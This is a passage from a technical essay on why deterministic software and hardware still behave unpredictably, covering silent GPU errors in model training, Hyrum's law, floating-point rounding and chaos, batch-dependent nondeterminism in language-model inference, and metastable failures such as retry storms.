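| Google's Gemini | an estimated one every week or two | unknown, because the number of chips isn't given |

These intervals are similar, but they don't measure quite the same thing. Meta counted errors that interrupted its training run, while ByteDance also looked for errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. All three could have missed some errors.

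ByteDance's detector uses a shortcut for checking matrix multiplication, the main calculation in training. Take this product:

[1 2; 3 4] × [5 6; 7 8] = [19 22; 43 50]

The rows of the answer add up to 41 and 93. The rows of the second matrix add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying the first matrix by those sums gives 1×11 + 2×15 = 41 and 3×11 + 4×15 = 93. If the GPU had produced 23 instead of 22, the first row would add up to 42 and the sums would disagree. For large matrices, this check takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. Ordinary rounding can also make the sums differ slightly, so the detector repeats suspicious calculations when the GPU would otherwise be idle. The detector slowed training by 0.86%.

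Unlike core 59, ByteDance's faulty GPUs didn't make the same mistake every time. Lei and colleagues ran one small training program 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run diverged. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs at the same company and found that the share of exact replays that went wrong ranged from 100% on some to one in 100 million on others. Even software that repeats every instruction in the same order is not deterministic on such a machine, unless we count physical conditions inside the chip as inputs.

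Engineers at ByteDance started ten training runs from the same saved state. The loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, jumped in six of them, and not always at the same step. Engineers usually suspect their own code when this happens, and Zheng and colleagues report that engineers often lose days or weeks looking for a software fault that isn't there.

Testing GPUs before use doesn't solve the problem. Only 25% of the errors that Zheng and colleagues tracked appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared about a year afterwards, which they attribute to gradual wear in the circuits. Estimates of how well standard tests work vary. Zheng and colleagues found that synthetic tests caught fewer than 40% of defective GPUs, while Lei and colleagues cite a detection rate of about 70% for diagnostic suites. The two figures may refer to different tests and different samples of GPUs.

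A silent error may do little damage or ruin a model. Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's checks and paired each with a healthy one. Both servers in a pair trained the same model, running the same instructions in the same order. Healthy servers always produced identical results, so any difference within a pair had to come from the faulty hardware. In a single training step, the errors changed the calculated adjustment to the weights by about 5% at most. Over many steps, the models' weights drifted apart while their loss stayed similar, so an engineer who watched only the loss would miss the drift. When the researchers gave existing models further training, the loss jumped on some of the faulty servers, and in some cases the weights became useless. Meta (2025) likewise warns that silent errors can go unnoticed for long periods unless they cause large deviations.

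### Relying on behaviour that nobody promised

Cloudflare's query worked as long as the database listed only one set of columns, which the company admits it had assumed. Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google, observed that such assumptions are almost unavoidable. Once enough people use an interface, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever its developers promise in the documentation. Engineers call this Hyrum's law.

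Dependencies like this form because programmers check their code against what another program does, and seldom against everything its documentation allows. Suppose a staff directory returns names in alphabetical order, although its documentation doesn't specify an order. A programmer writes a phone list that displays the names as they arrive, and sees that it looks right. Two years later, the directory's developers switch to a faster way of storing names, and the order changes. The directory still works as documented, but the phone list is no longer alphabetical.

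Each additional user is another chance for a dependency to form. If one user in 10,000 relies on a particular undocumented behaviour, a program with 100 users has a 1% chance of having at least one such user, and a program with 50,000 users has a chance of over 99%. This explains why maintainers of popular software often find that a seemingly harmless change breaks something. Hyrum's law is still a rule of thumb, and "every behaviour" is surely an exaggeration.

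Developers can discourage these dependencies by making undocumented behaviour vary. In the programming language Go, the designers did this for a common kind of table by changing the order in which a program visits its entries from one run to the next. A programmer who relies on the order will probably notice within a few tests. The designers gave up some reproducibility so that later changes to the language would cause fewer surprises.

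### Systems with no single designer

Cloudflare owned both the database and the proxy, so one company could in principle have traced the dependency in advance. In *Large-Scale Complex IT Systems*, Sommerville and colleagues describe coalitions of systems, where different organisations own the parts and nobody has authority over the whole. Each owner can change or replace its system without consulting the others, and some owners may be competitors.

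Sommerville and colleagues' main example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index of US shares fell by more than 600 points in about ten minutes, then recovered most of the loss within minutes. An official inquiry found that a single sale of $4.1 billion of futures contracts triggered the fall. Trading programs owned by competing firms reacted to the sale and then to one another. Sommerville and colleagues say that the crash was caused by conditions the programs' owners probably could not have foreseen, and not by a software bug.

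A large system can be hard to predict because of epistemic or inherent complexity. In epistemic complexity, the relationships between the system's parts are fairly stable, but there are too many for anyone to understand. Better tools and records can help. In inherent complexity, the relationships themselves change depending on how people use the system and what happens around it, so engineers can't analyse them fully during development. Cloudflare's outage looks more like a case of epistemic complexity, and the Flash Crash more like one of inherent complexity.

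Sommerville and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely predict a coalition's behaviour. They also call complex systems nondeterministic, but their argument doesn't establish this, since the trading programs may all have been deterministic. Each firm keeps its program's state secret, so nobody can assemble the information a forecast would need. Partial forecasts may still be possible, and they suggest estimating the probability that a system keeps essential properties such as safety. They also want designers, who can't expect to prevent every failure, to plan for recovery.

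### Whether the surprise lies in the input

A defender of the inference from fixed code could reply that these examples don't count against it, because the ticket machine and the trading programs did what their code required and the surprise came from their inputs.

This is a good reply when the question is who was at fault. Facebook's programmers weren't to blame for the files lost because of core 59. The CrowdStrike case is less clear, because the new rule did harm only in combination with a fault in the sensor, and CrowdStrike made both.

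Someone who knows a program's code can make a conditional forecast, such as "if the file has more than 200 features, the proxy will crash". To predict what the proxy will do next month, they also have to predict how many features the file will have.

Suppose a service depends on 30 conditions in its environment, and each independently stays within its expected range on 99.9% of days. The chance that all 30 do so is 97% for one day, 41% for a 30-day month, and about 1 in 57,000 for a year. Many unexpected inputs are harmless, so the service won't necessarily fail that often. But a year-long forecast that assumes a normal environment will almost certainly be wrong about the environment at some point, even if the forecaster understands the code perfectly.

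Developers have less to predict if they make a program respond the same way to a whole class of bad inputs. If Cloudflare's proxy had rejected any oversized file and kept using the previous one, people could have predicted that traffic would keep flowing without foreseeing the permission change. Cloudflare now plans to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users. Such a check catches only problems that somebody thought to test for, and it depends on a processor that calculates correctly.

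## Small numerical differences that change the outcome

A processor stores each number with a limited number of digits, so it has to round even when it is working correctly. The rounding error is usually far too small to matter, but in some calculations it grows large enough to change the result, and in others it changes which of two nearly equal options is selected. A language model selects a token at every step, so small rounding differences can lead it to give different answers to the same question even at temperature 0.

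### Errors that double

Sensitive dependence means that a tiny difference in state grows into a large difference in later behaviour. The Patriot clock's error grew steadily instead, because the clock lost the same fraction of a second at every tick. Halving that loss would have doubled the time the clock took to drift by a given amount. If an error doubles at every step, halving it at the start delays its growth to a given size by only one step.

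The standard example is the logistic map, which replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), then does the same to the result. Here are two sequences whose starting values differ by 0.0001:

| Step | Starting from 0.3 | Starting from 0.3001 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0220 | 0.0005 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.4755 | 0.0278 |
| 12 | 0.5542 | 0.1465 | 0.4077 |
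| 14 | 0.0464 | 1.0000 | 0.9536 |

If we write x as sin²θ, the next value is 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ). Each step doubles the angle and any error in it. The error in x grows by more than a factor of two at some steps and less at others, but it doubles on average until it is as large as the range of x.

Double precision, the usual format for scientific calculation, keeps 53 binary digits. When errors double at each step, an error in the last digit reaches the first after about 50 steps, and the calculated value is then useless as an estimate of the true one. A format with 113 binary digits would delay this to about 110 steps. Forecasting 1,000 steps would require knowing the starting value to about 300 decimal places and carrying that many digits through the calculation.

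The program remains deterministic. Two runs from the same stored number give the same value at step 1,000, even though both differ from the true sequence. *Introduction to Nonlinear Dynamics* (Bradley, 2018) defines chaos as complex behaviour in a deterministic nonlinear system, with sensitive dependence as one of its two special properties.

Li (2004), in *When Chaos Meets Computers*, found that computers cannot show the true long-run behaviour of some chaotic systems, even at high precision. One is the Bernoulli shift, which doubles x and drops the whole-number part. In binary, this moves every digit one place to the left and discards the first. A number with 53 binary places therefore reaches 0 within 53 steps and stays there, while the true sequence from almost any starting point never settles. Li adds that the result doesn't carry over directly to most chaotic systems.

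The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across sensitive dependence by accident in 1961. He wanted to repeat part of a simulated weather forecast, so he typed in numbers from an earlier printout. The printout gave three decimal places, but the computer had stored six. The new run followed the old one at first, but then the difference between them doubled about every four simulated days. By the second month, the two forecasts no longer resembled each other.

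### Which programs are sensitive

In *Experimental evidence of chaotic dynamics in computer hardware*, Mytkowicz, Bradley and Diwan (2007) tested whether small differences in a computer's state lead to large differences in its speed. They ran bzip2, a file-compression program, on an IBM processor and recorded how many instructions it completed per clock cycle. They then found moments when the processor seemed to be in nearly the same state and compared its speed afterward. The differences grew exponentially for about a billion cycles, or 0.8 seconds, until they were as large as the variation in the whole run. *Computer systems are dynamical systems* (Mytkowicz, Diwan and Bradley, 2009) later made the general case for treating computers this way.

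The 2007 result is suggestive but narrow. It covers one program, bzip2, on one processor, and Mytkowicz and colleagues warn that their methods are highly sensitive to noise and to the analyst's choices. It also concerns only bzip2's speed, which doesn't affect the compressed file.

Not every program behaves like bzip2. Berry, Perez and Temam had earlier studied several programs on a simulated processor in *Chaos in computer performance*. According to Mytkowicz and colleagues, some of those programs showed strong signs of chaos, while others ran in a regular cycle or varied in complicated but non-chaotic ways. Behavior also depends on the hardware. In a 2012 talk, also titled *Chaos in computer performance*, Bradley reported that the pattern for one simple program changed completely on a different Intel processor.

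The results of most everyday programs aren't sensitive to small numerical differences. Sums of whole numbers are exact as long as they fit in memory, so they have no error to grow. The daily restart clears most wrong counts in the hospital's ticket machine. Other programs shrink their errors. A common way to find the square root of 2 is to repeatedly replace a guess x with the average of x and 2/x. Two guesses that start at 1 and 1.1 differ by 0.1, then by about 0.04, 0.002 and 0.000002 after the next three steps.

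A comparison can enlarge a small numerical difference, even in a program whose other steps shrink such differences. Suppose a bank approves loans for applicants who score at least 600. Almost all scores are too far from 600 for a rounding error of 0.0001 to change the decision, but the same error could reverse it for an applicant who scores 599.99995.

### Why the order of addition matters

On paper, (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). On a computer, the two can differ because it rounds after each addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by an AI company, gives an extreme example, in which 1e20 stands for 1 followed by 20 zeros:

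- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In double precision, the numbers closest to 1e20 are 16,384 apart. Adding 0.1 therefore has no effect, and the subtraction leaves 0. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the result is 0.1.

Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits may have to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4, which total 1012. If one processor core adds them from left to right, each 4 is lost to rounding and the answer is 1000. If one core adds 1000 and 4 while another adds 4 and 4, they get 1000 and 8, which add up to 1008 and round to 1010.

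Language models usually run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits, or between two and three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum is just large enough to round the total up to the next available value, about 1.0078. If 1 comes second, both small numbers are rounded away and the total is 1.

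### How other users affect an answer

Thinking Machines Lab traces the variation in language models' answers at temperature 0 to the following steps:

1. A server groups requests that arrive close together into a batch, because a GPU works more efficiently on many requests at once.
2. For each request, the model multiplies large matrices, which means adding up thousands of products.
3. If the batch is large, each core of the GPU can calculate whole sums by itself. If the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then add the parts.
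4. Splitting a sum changes the order of addition, and so the rounding.
5. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service.

A calculation repeats exactly when all its inputs are the same. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got identical results. But when it calculated one row alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, the results differed by as much as 1,669. The difference was this large partly because the sums contained products of up to about a million, and the example seems chosen to make the effect visible.

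*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) suggests that batch size routinely changes a request's result. With Nvidia's standard matrix software, the result differed from that of the same request run alone at eleven of the twelve batch sizes tested. The twelfth batch presumably contained only that request.

In the state-machine model, the server is deterministic if its inputs include everyone's requests and how they are batched. Each user sees only their own request, so the server seems random to them. The server lacks batch invariance, the property that a model's output for one request doesn't depend on which other requests are processed with it.

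### From a rounding error to a different text

At temperature 0, a rounding error changes the text only if it changes which token has the highest score, which can happen when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues show a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the two answers continued with different words.

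Fu, Martínez and colleagues measured such changes for four models on several kinds of chip in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026). Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied most, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. This is expected from the arithmetic. If there are two candidates and a rounding error changes the gap between their scores by a small amount d, the probability p of the first changes by about d × p × (1 − p). That is 0.25d when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01d when p is 0.99. Rounding errors therefore have fewer chances to change the output of a model that gives most of its chosen tokens a probability near 1, or that gives short answers.

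Once one token differs, the model calculates every later token from text that includes the difference. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) processed 350 requests one at a time, then again in changing batches, and asked for 512 tokens each time. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but almost none matched between the first difference and the second. This measure exaggerates how far the meaning drifts, because an extra word in one text shifts every later token, even if the rest means the same thing.

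When a language model always chooses the top token, small numerical errors leave its output unchanged for a long stretch, until two tokens are nearly tied and an error changes which one is chosen. In the logistic map, by contrast, the error grows from the first step.

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large language model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended partway through a sentence about Feynman's birthplace. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. Nearly all the variety came from later differences among the 992.

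A different text often contains the same answer. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load:

| Model | Problems where the text changed | Problems where the final answer changed | Lowest and highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 (60%) | 33 (2.5%) | 93.7% and 94.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 (37%) | 16 (1.2%) | 94.6% and 94.9% |

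Overall accuracy hardly moved because some answers changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. The effect here is negligible for evaluating the model overall, but it matters to someone who depends on the answer to a particular problem. It matters more if the output controls something, since a changed token may lead an AI agent to run a different command.

### The rival explanation

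Many people think the variation occurs because a GPU's cores run in parallel and add their results to a shared total in an unpredictable order, as each one finishes, so the rounding changes from run to run. Thinking Machines Lab quotes a version of this explanation from the paper by Yuan, Li and colleagues.

Some GPU programs add results in the order they arrive, but Thinking Machines Lab says that a language model typically doesn't do this when it generates text. Either one core finishes a sum, or the model's software combines the parts in a fixed order. The 1,000 repeated multiplications support this, because they gave identical results despite using parallel cores and rounded numbers. Gond and colleagues also say that the relevant GPU programs don't add results in order of arrival.

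An uncontrolled order of addition better explains nondeterminism in training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its model, says this is typically the cause, often because the software adds results as they arrive.

The two explanations need different fixes. If batch size is the cause, processing each request alone is enough to make the answers repeat, though it is slow. That would not work if the order in which cores finish were the cause, because the answers would vary even for a user who had the machine to themselves.

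### More digits

The experiments of Yuan, Li and colleagues don't decide between the two explanations, because they changed the whole configuration instead of repeating one. They ran four models at temperature 0 in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. They did this in three number formats. The table shows how much the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, varied across the 12 configurations on two sets of mathematics problems:

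| Format | Binary digits | Standard deviation on AIME'24 (percentage points) | Standard deviation on MATH500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 9.15 | 1.04 |
| FP16 | 11 | 5.74 | 1.12 |
| FP32 | 24 | 0 | 0.12 |

AIME'24 comes from a US mathematics competition and has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. That can still make one model look better than another when the only difference is the hardware. This model also writes out long chains of reasoning, so near-ties have many chances to occur. The variation was smaller for the two models that didn't reason at length.

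On MATH500, more than 90% of the problems produced different texts across configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The extra digits in FP32 shrink the rounding errors, so fewer near-ties are close enough to flip, although the result of addition still depends on its order.

FP32 doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan, Li and colleagues offer a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and with it fewer than 3.4% of the problems produced different texts.

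### Fixing the order, and what it costs

The other remedy keeps the short format and fixes the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab wrote matrix software that uses the same procedure for every batch size. In the part of the model that uses earlier text, the lab fixed the size of each piece of a sum instead of the number of pieces, so a sum over 1,000 positions always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whatever else the GPU is doing. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

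In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with an improved one. Later in 2025, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a widely used serving program.

Several groups have since tried to get the same result more cheaply:

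- Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens in the usual way, then recalculate them in groups of a fixed size, so that the rounding in the check is always the same. The server keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the next one from the check and continues from there. Only users who ask for repeatable answers pay for the check.
- *CoRun* (2026) pads each batch to a fixed shape, and *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch's size and shape. The standard GPU software then adds in the same order each time.
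- Xin and colleagues observe that many fast GPU programs are already batch-invariant, and that the trouble comes from the server choosing among them according to the batch. Their system, Detent, fixes those choices in advance.

DeepSeek-V4's developers built batch-invariant software for the model from the start, and describe the extra cost as negligible.

When few requests need repeatable output, checking only those can be much faster than running every request in a deterministic mode. With 11 requests in progress, Gond and colleagues' server generated 931 tokens a second in normal operation. SGLang's deterministic mode slowed all 11 requests, even if only one needed repeatable output, and reduced the total to 415 tokens a second. With checking applied only to that one request, the total was 911 tokens a second.

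Xin and colleagues report that Detent takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two serving programs. These figures depend on adjusting Detent to the expected traffic. In the worst mismatch they tested between expected and actual traffic, Detent took more than four times as long as a properly adjusted version.

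Comparisons between the methods are less reliable, because each group tests its own system against its rivals'. Gond and colleagues found that their method added 3% to the typical response time when 2% of requests had to be repeatable. Xin and colleagues' measurements of the same method under similar traffic imply about 20%, but they used a newer version of SGLang and a different variant of the GPU, which may account for much of the gap. *CoRun* found that the checking method suits a server with few repeatable requests but becomes slow when every request has to be repeatable.

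None of these methods guarantees the same text everywhere. Xin and colleagues' guarantee holds only for the same model, hardware, software and settings, so a user who sends the same question next year may get different text if the server has different GPUs.

### Whether identical output is the right goal

*Stochastic CHAOS* argues that a language model defines a range of possible answers with different probabilities, and that insisting on one answer hides the rest. If a model would give a dangerous reply in 1 of every 100 random samples, a single answer at temperature 0 will probably look safe, and repeating it will never show the danger. Drawing 300 random samples gives a tester about a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous reply. *Stochastic CHAOS* recommends that developers aim for stable frequencies and stable meaning instead of identical answers.

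This is a strong argument against judging a model by one answer at temperature 0, but a weaker one against repeatable software. SGLang's deterministic mode lets users set a seed for each request at temperatures above 0, so repeating a request with the same seed repeats the random choices. Xin and colleagues generated 512 answers at temperature 1 and reproduced every one exactly in different batches. A tester can therefore draw 300 samples with 300 seeds, estimate how often the model gives bad answers, and reproduce any of them for study. Variation from batching is a poor substitute for random sampling because its size depends on the server's traffic rather than on anyone's choice.

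Repeatability also lets outsiders check a model. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, points out that nobody can audit a model's trillion weights by reading them. If the process repeats exactly, an auditor can still check that the claimed inputs produce the claimed outputs. *Stochastic CHAOS* accepts that exact repetition is valuable for debugging, regression testing and some audits, so the disagreement is mostly about whether exact repetition should be the default. Gond and colleagues' method makes it optional.

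Identical numbers also matter in training. In reinforcement learning, one program generates a model's answers and another recalculates their token probabilities to adjust the weights. Small differences between the two programs' numbers can build up. In a test by Xin and colleagues on a small model, the reward, which measures how well the model does its training task, fell from 0.733 to 0.436 within about 200 steps. When both programs produced identical numbers, the reward reached 0.843. They report one run of each kind. Thinking Machines Lab also saw training collapse, but found that a statistical correction for the mismatch also prevented it.

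### Repeating an answer and predicting it

Batch invariance makes a language model's output reproducible, but not predictable in any useful way. Someone with the same model, hardware and software can find out the output in advance by running the model first, much as someone can predict a pseudo-random number generator by running a copy on a second computer. Before anyone ran the Feynman request, there was no practical way to tell from the code whether the output would contain "Queens".

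We also can't predict from a repeatable answer how the model will respond to a slightly different question. Determinism guarantees the same answer only for the same input, and a reworded question such as "Tell me about Feynman" is a new input. *Stochastic CHAOS* reports that models which seemed perfectly reliable on standard prompts often failed when the researchers paraphrased or reordered those prompts. A customer-service model might always give the correct refund policy for one wording of a question and always give the wrong policy for another.

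## Feedback that keeps a system failing after the cause is gone

A small difference can also determine whether a service recovers from a brief disturbance. In the AWS outage of October 2025, EC2's lease manager stayed overloaded for about three hours after engineers restored the DNS records. Such failures are hard to foresee from the code alone because the same program, under the same demand, may answer every request or almost none, depending on what happened a few minutes earlier.

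### Triggers and sustaining effects

A metastable failure continues after its trigger has ended because a feedback loop, called the sustaining effect, keeps the system from doing useful work. The trigger may be a burst of traffic, a broken machine or a bad update. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term for failures that engineers had given many names, such as retry storms and death spirals.

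Bronson and colleagues regard the feedback loop as the root cause, because many triggers can start the same loop. Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, agrees and describes the resulting system as "down but up".

Plain overload ends by itself. If a server falls 1,000 requests behind and can handle 200 more per second than arrive, it catches up in five seconds. A cascade is a failure that spreads from one component to the next, for instance when a server crashes and its traffic overloads its neighbours. A metastable failure may spread this way, but it needs only one server and the programs that send it requests.

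### A retry storm

Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second, and users send 800. If a user's app gets no answer within one second, it sends the request again, up to three attempts in all. The server processes attempts in the order they arrive and can't detect when an app has stopped waiting. The app ignores late answers, so the server's work on them is wasted.

If the server pauses for 0.9 seconds, nothing much happens. The first request waits 0.9 seconds, later ones wait less as the server catches up, and no attempt times out. A pause of 1.25 seconds has a very different result:

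| Seconds since the pause began | New requests in that second | Retries in that second | Wait for an attempt that arrives at the end of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 800 | 0 | 1.05 seconds |
| 1 to 2 | 800 | 800 | 1.65 seconds |
| 2 to 3 | 800 | 1,600 | 3.05 seconds |

By the third second, the apps are making all three attempts for every request, so the server receives 2,400 attempts a second. The server returned to full speed at 1.25 seconds, but it can handle only 1,000 attempts a second, and each one has expired by the time the server reaches it. A chart of requests handled per second would show 1,000, which looks better than the usual 800, although no user is getting an answer. Limiting the queue to 2,000 places wouldn't help, because an attempt at the back would still wait two seconds.

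The queue shrinks only when the server receives fewer than 1,000 attempts a second. Each request still produces three attempts, so demand has to fall below about 333 requests a second. If an operator turned away half the users, the remaining 400 requests a second would produce 1,200 attempts, and the queue would keep growing. At 300 requests a second, there are 900 attempts and the queue shrinks. Once waits drop below a second, the retries stop and demand can safely return to 800 requests a second.

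If the apps accepted late answers, about a third of the server's work would still be useful, because a third of the attempts it handles would be the first for their request. Users would get about 333 late answers a second.

### Stable, vulnerable and overloaded ranges

At 800 requests a second, this server can stay healthy or stay broken. At other levels of demand, only one of these is possible:

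| Demand (requests a second) | Range | After a temporary trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Below 333 | Stable | The server recovers by itself |
| 333 to 1,000 | Vulnerable | The server may recover or stay broken |
| Above 1,000 | Overloaded | The server can't keep up even without a trigger |

In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of the lower boundary. Feedback can multiply a system's load, or divide its capacity, by up to some maximum factor. The system always recovers if its normal load is below its capacity divided by that factor. If each request can be retried twice, the factor is three, because one request can become three. If retries are unlimited, there is no stable range.

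Staying in the stable range is expensive. To serve 800 requests a second within that range, the operator would need capacity for more than 2,400, or 2.4 times as many servers, and most of them would sit idle on a normal day. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache, a fast store of recent results, answers 90% of requests, the database can support 3,000 a second. But if the cache loses its contents, the database receives ten times what it can handle. Its answers then time out before they can be stored in the cache, so the cache stays empty.

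In contrast, a Cassandra database cluster running at 10% to 30% of capacity recovered on its own from a large spike as soon as the trigger ended. Most operators won't pay for that much spare capacity. Charapko (2024), one of the researchers who introduced the term, tells engineers in a talk that running in the vulnerable range is acceptable as long as they understand their workloads and protect the weak components.

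### Metastable failures in practice

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures. They added one from inside Twitter, which made 22 failures at 11 organisations. At least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable. About a third of the public incidents lasted between four and ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days.

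Retries sustained 11 of the 21 public incidents according to the paper's text, and its table lists retries for a twelfth. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors or hidden faults, and about 35% of incidents involved a spike in load. In more than half of the incidents, engineers had to reduce the load directly before the system recovered.

We can't tell from the study what share of all failures are metastable, because companies mainly publish reports about severe incidents. Huang and colleagues also had to use their judgement where a report was vague, and they mark several cases as only plausible.

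The Twitter failure had nothing to do with retries. It involved garbage collection, the automatic freeing of unused memory in languages such as Java. Engineers were testing a long-established service at peak load on a busy day when it entered this loop:

1. The extra load made the queue of unfinished requests longer.
2. Unfinished requests occupy memory, so garbage collection had more to examine and took longer.
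3. Garbage collection used processor time that the requests needed, so they finished more slowly.
4. The queue grew longer still.

The load peaked about 48 minutes into the test. Operators started to reduce it at 83 minutes and cut it again at 106. For the next 12 minutes, the load was more than 20% lower than before the peak, yet the queue was more than 50% longer and the share of successful requests was still falling. The service met its target again only after the operators restarted it.

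Huang and colleagues couldn't prove from correlations in Twitter's data that this loop was the cause, so they reproduced it in a small Java program. The queue also stayed long and garbage collection stayed high in that program after the load had fallen. Giving the program more memory let it survive longer triggers but didn't remove the risk.

In another experiment, they briefly took processor time away from a MongoDB database whose clients retried each request up to four times:

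| Processor time removed | Duration | Normal load (requests a second) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Never recovered |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that failed, clients' attempts rose to about 20,000 a second while successful requests fell to about 600. An engineer who saw only the 9-second trigger could easily have concluded that the database was safe.

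### Predicting recovery times

Load tests find such thresholds slowly, because each one can take a day or more to set up and run. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) replaces many of these tests with calculation. Its model describes a server by the number of requests in its queue and the number of timed-out requests waiting for a retry. It gives a rate for each event that can change these numbers, such as an arrival, a completed request or a retry. The model is a Markov chain, meaning that what happens next depends only on the current pair of numbers and on chance.

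In the paper's main example, a server can handle an average of 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds for an answer and retry up to three times. Without retries, a queue of 100 would shrink by an average of half a request a second and empty in roughly 200 seconds. In a simulation with retries, a spike in demand filled the queue, which was still full 600 seconds after the spike ended.

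The model can show whether the queue tends to grow or shrink for each combination of queue length and waiting retries. Small queues tend to shrink, but a queue of more than about 65 requests tends to grow if enough retries are waiting. Engineers can map these tendencies in milliseconds and see which settings are risky. They can also use the model to estimate how long recovery will take and whether a proposed remedy will shorten it.

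One of its results is that the server becomes metastable when the queue has room for more than about 90 requests. This makes sense because the server takes nine seconds to handle 90 requests, and clients wait no longer than that. An engineer who lengthens the queue to avoid turning requests away may therefore cause a much worse failure.

In the model, cutting arrivals to 8 a second also restores the server quickly, and a simulation confirmed this. Huang and colleagues' formula gives a stable limit of only 2.5 a second (10 divided by four attempts). The two results are compatible because the formula's limit is the rate at which recovery is guaranteed even if every attempt times out. Here the queue holds only about 100 requests, so many attempts probably still succeed and keep the load below four times the demand.

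In this model a full queue always empties eventually, because a long enough run of quick answers and few arrivals will occur by chance. But the wait may be too long to help an operator. For an example with two servers, Alvaro and colleagues calculate that the system needs about 10 million seconds, or 116 days, to settle into its long-run behaviour.

The probabilities are only as accurate as the model's fit to a real service. When the model used the server's true settings, its predictions differed noticeably from those of a detailed simulation. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) had to adjust the model's arrival rate to 9.43 and its timeout to 10.54 seconds to make the two agree. The simulation also leaves out much of a real service, and they propose combining such models with programs that imitate the service more closely.

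### Components that destabilise one another

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) that growing load and shrinking capacity are symptoms, and they look for the cause in how components fit together.

They give each component a number for how far it is from its goal, with zero meaning that it has arrived. For a server, this is the number of queued requests beyond what it can handle in one step. For a client, it is the number of unanswered requests above a normal level. A component's own actions never increase its own number, but they may increase its neighbour's or stop it from falling:

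- The client retries its unanswered requests, which lengthens the server's queue.
- The server spends time on retries of requests it has already answered, which does nothing to reduce the client's unanswered requests.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues call this kind of circle a metastable fault. They prove that, under their assumptions, a system without one can't have a metastable failure. Engineers could therefore rule out the failure by checking components in pairs, without simulating the whole system. Unlike the Markov model, the method doesn't estimate recovery times.

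Whether a system with such a fault fails depends on scheduling, the order in which components do their work. In one simulated retry storm, the server can handle 35 requests per step and receives 30 new ones, and the client repeats each unanswered request every four steps without limit. The client accepts late answers, so the only wasted work is answering the same request twice. After a long enough surge, the server fails permanently if it takes requests in order of arrival, but it can recover without rejecting any requests if it handles new ones before retries.

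The same change would let the server in the earlier example recover, even though late answers are worthless there. It receives 800 first attempts a second and can handle 1,000, so every user whose request arrives after the 1.25-second pause would get an answer in time. The threshold of 333 therefore depends on the server working in order of arrival, as well as on capacity, demand and the number of retries. This is good evidence that load amplification doesn't fully explain the failure. But in practice the server may not recognise every retry. For example, when an impatient user reloads a page, the request looks new.

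Farahbakhsh and colleagues also object to Markov models that ignore a system's history. Suppose one queue contains 100 new requests and another contains 100 expired ones. A model that only counts requests treats the queues as identical, but the server will do useful work only on the new requests. Alvaro and colleagues partly compensate for this by adjusting their model to match simulations that track each request.

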